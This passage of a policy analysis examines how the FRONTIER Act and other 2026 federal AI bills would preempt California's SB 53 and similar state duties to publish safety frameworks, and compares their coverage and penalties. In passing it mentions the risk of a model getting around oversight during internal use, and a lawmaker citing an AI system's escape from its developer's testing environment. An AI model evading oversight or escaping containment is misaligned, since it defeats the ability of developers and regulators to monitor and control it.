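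The sponsors evidently wanted more than either reading gives them. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* promises a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, but leaving three existing state laws in operation alongside the federal one would still create a small patchwork. A judge who gave weight to that purpose might treat every state disclosure duty as new relative to federal law. But courts start with the text, and the word "new" has to exclude some state duties. As long as that word stays in the bill, California would have a better argument here than any it had under the House moratorium.

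#### Duties outside the three subjects

Even if a court applied the ban to existing laws, the ban would not cover SB 53's duty to comply with a framework, because that duty is not disclosure, an outside audit or incident reporting. A developer could reply that the ban applies to obligations "with respect to" those subjects, and that a promise in a published framework is closely connected with publishing the framework.

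That reply is unconvincing, since a company can keep or break a promise without disclosing anything. So the bill might stop California from suing a company for failing to publish a framework, while still letting it sue a company for violating one.

The bill would also treat the parts of a transparency report differently. A summary of tests for weapons-related capabilities is clearly disclosure about catastrophic risk, but a state could probably still require a list of supported languages because it doesn't concern that risk. AB 2013 also survives because its summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk, although the sponsors had expected the June draft to preempt it.

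#### What federal law would require instead

The federal framework duty uses the same verbs as SB 53, "write, implement, comply with" and "publish". It lists nine topics, compared with ten in SB 53. The list omits how a developer manages risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, although developers would still have to send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. It also has no separate topic on applying mitigations, though a later item refers to "such mitigation" as if there were one.

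In other respects the federal duties go further than the state ones:

- The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. California's law gives nobody an express power to do this.
- Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework, and would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.
- A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the department the full version.

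The rule against false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so a false claim elsewhere about following the framework would not breach it.

Each day of a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general who opted in to receive federal incident reports could sue for these penalties, but a federal suit over the same violation would block or pause theirs.

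If the ban reaches existing state laws, the public could be left with less than it has now. The ban would take effect immediately, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework. During that time, neither California nor the federal government could penalize a company for having no framework on its website.

The other gap arises because California and the federal bill define covered developers differently. California's only financial threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. The federal framework duty applies to frontier developers that, over three years, have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework in California but not under the federal bill. The bill would also cover some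 companies that California's law does not, such as a start-up with little revenue and billions in investment. Congress could close the first gap by delaying the ban and the second by limiting the ban to developers subject to the federal duty.

Unlike the June draft, which would end preemption after three years, the FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no end date. States would not get their powers back unless Congress acted.

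The narrower wording won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. The group later called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

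### Federal floors and unpublished drafts

Congress could also set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed. Federal health privacy rules, for example, generally override contrary state law but leave stricter state protections in force. Press reports in November 2026 described similar House plans to preserve stronger state AI laws.

If the federal duty were a floor, California could sue the developer in the example under SB 53, as long as the state's duty was at least as strong. Duties that differ only in degree are easy to compare, since a 15-day deadline is clearly stronger than a 30-day one. Duties that differ in kind are harder. If federal law required a short summary that the public could understand and a state required a long technical file, lawyers could argue for years about which was stronger. A drafter could avoid much of this dispute by preserving any state duty that a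 developer can meet while also meeting the federal one.

In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill but had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

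The reported terms do not include a duty to publish a framework, though reporters may have left one out because they naturally concentrate on the power to block a model. A duty of care would not replace a publication duty. If the bill also overrode SB 53, a company that took every reasonable precaution could lawfully tell the public nothing about them.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which would also have overridden some state laws. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the leaked version is a poor guide to what would happen to publication duties.

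### One national document or several

Supporters of a single federal rule worry about many states each requiring their own documents. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". Small differences in wording can be expensive if a company has to prepare a separate framework for each state, have lawyers check every version, and make sure no two contradict each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

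Publication duties so far seem to place little burden on companies. Bullock described the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, and OpenAI uses one document for both California and the European Union. Readers in every state can also read the same framework on a public website. As long as the laws don't conflict, a company can write one document that satisfies the strictest of them.

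Writing one document to satisfy the strictest state is convenient, but it means that state's legislature in effect decides what companies tell the whole country. New York's oversight office could make detailed rules for frameworks next year, and a company based in Texas would have to follow them everywhere or stop offering its models in New York. People who think Congress should make national policy can fairly object to this, even if the paperwork is cheap.

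The same fact makes the loss larger if Congress displaces state duties without replacing them. Readers in all fifty states would lose documents that three states now require, although some companies would keep publishing, as they did before any law required it. The companies most likely to stop are those that already publish the least. Bullock gave the example of xAI, whose framework under SB 53 describes its safety practices only in cursory and general terms.

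The xAI example also supports a federal rule. According to Bullock, California has no realistic way to make the company write a better framework, because the law specifies little beyond the topics to cover. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents, and it has far more experience writing technical rules than any state agency. But it might not use that power, since Bullock noted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns. A weak federal rule that displaced the state laws could leave the public with documents no better than xAI's and states unable to require better ones.

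States have also been quicker to legislate. Bullock worried more that preemption would stop the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, instead saw the pace of change as a reason for Congress to act. She cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

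The two sides disagree less about publication duties than they appear to. The public would lose little, and companies would avoid the risk of conflicting rules, if a federal duty covered the same companies, took effect the day the state duties ended, and let state attorneys general enforce it. The main difficulty would be limiting the preemption clause to the state duties that the federal duty replaces.

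### The proposals side by side

| Text and status | Preemption wording | State duty to publish a framework | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate moratorium, June 2025.** Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 | The House's list, including "documentation", as a condition of broadband money | Enforceable if the state gave up the money | None |
| **Great American AI Act, June 2026.** Discussion draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Probably unenforceable | Framework, transparency report and audits |
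| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026.** Referred to House committees | "New substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Unenforceable if the state created it later; existing duties depend on the meaning of "new" | Framework, transparency report and audits, with a year to publish the first framework |
| **Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026.** No text published by mid-September | Reported to override state AI laws | Unclear without a text | Reported duty of care, with no reported duty to publish |
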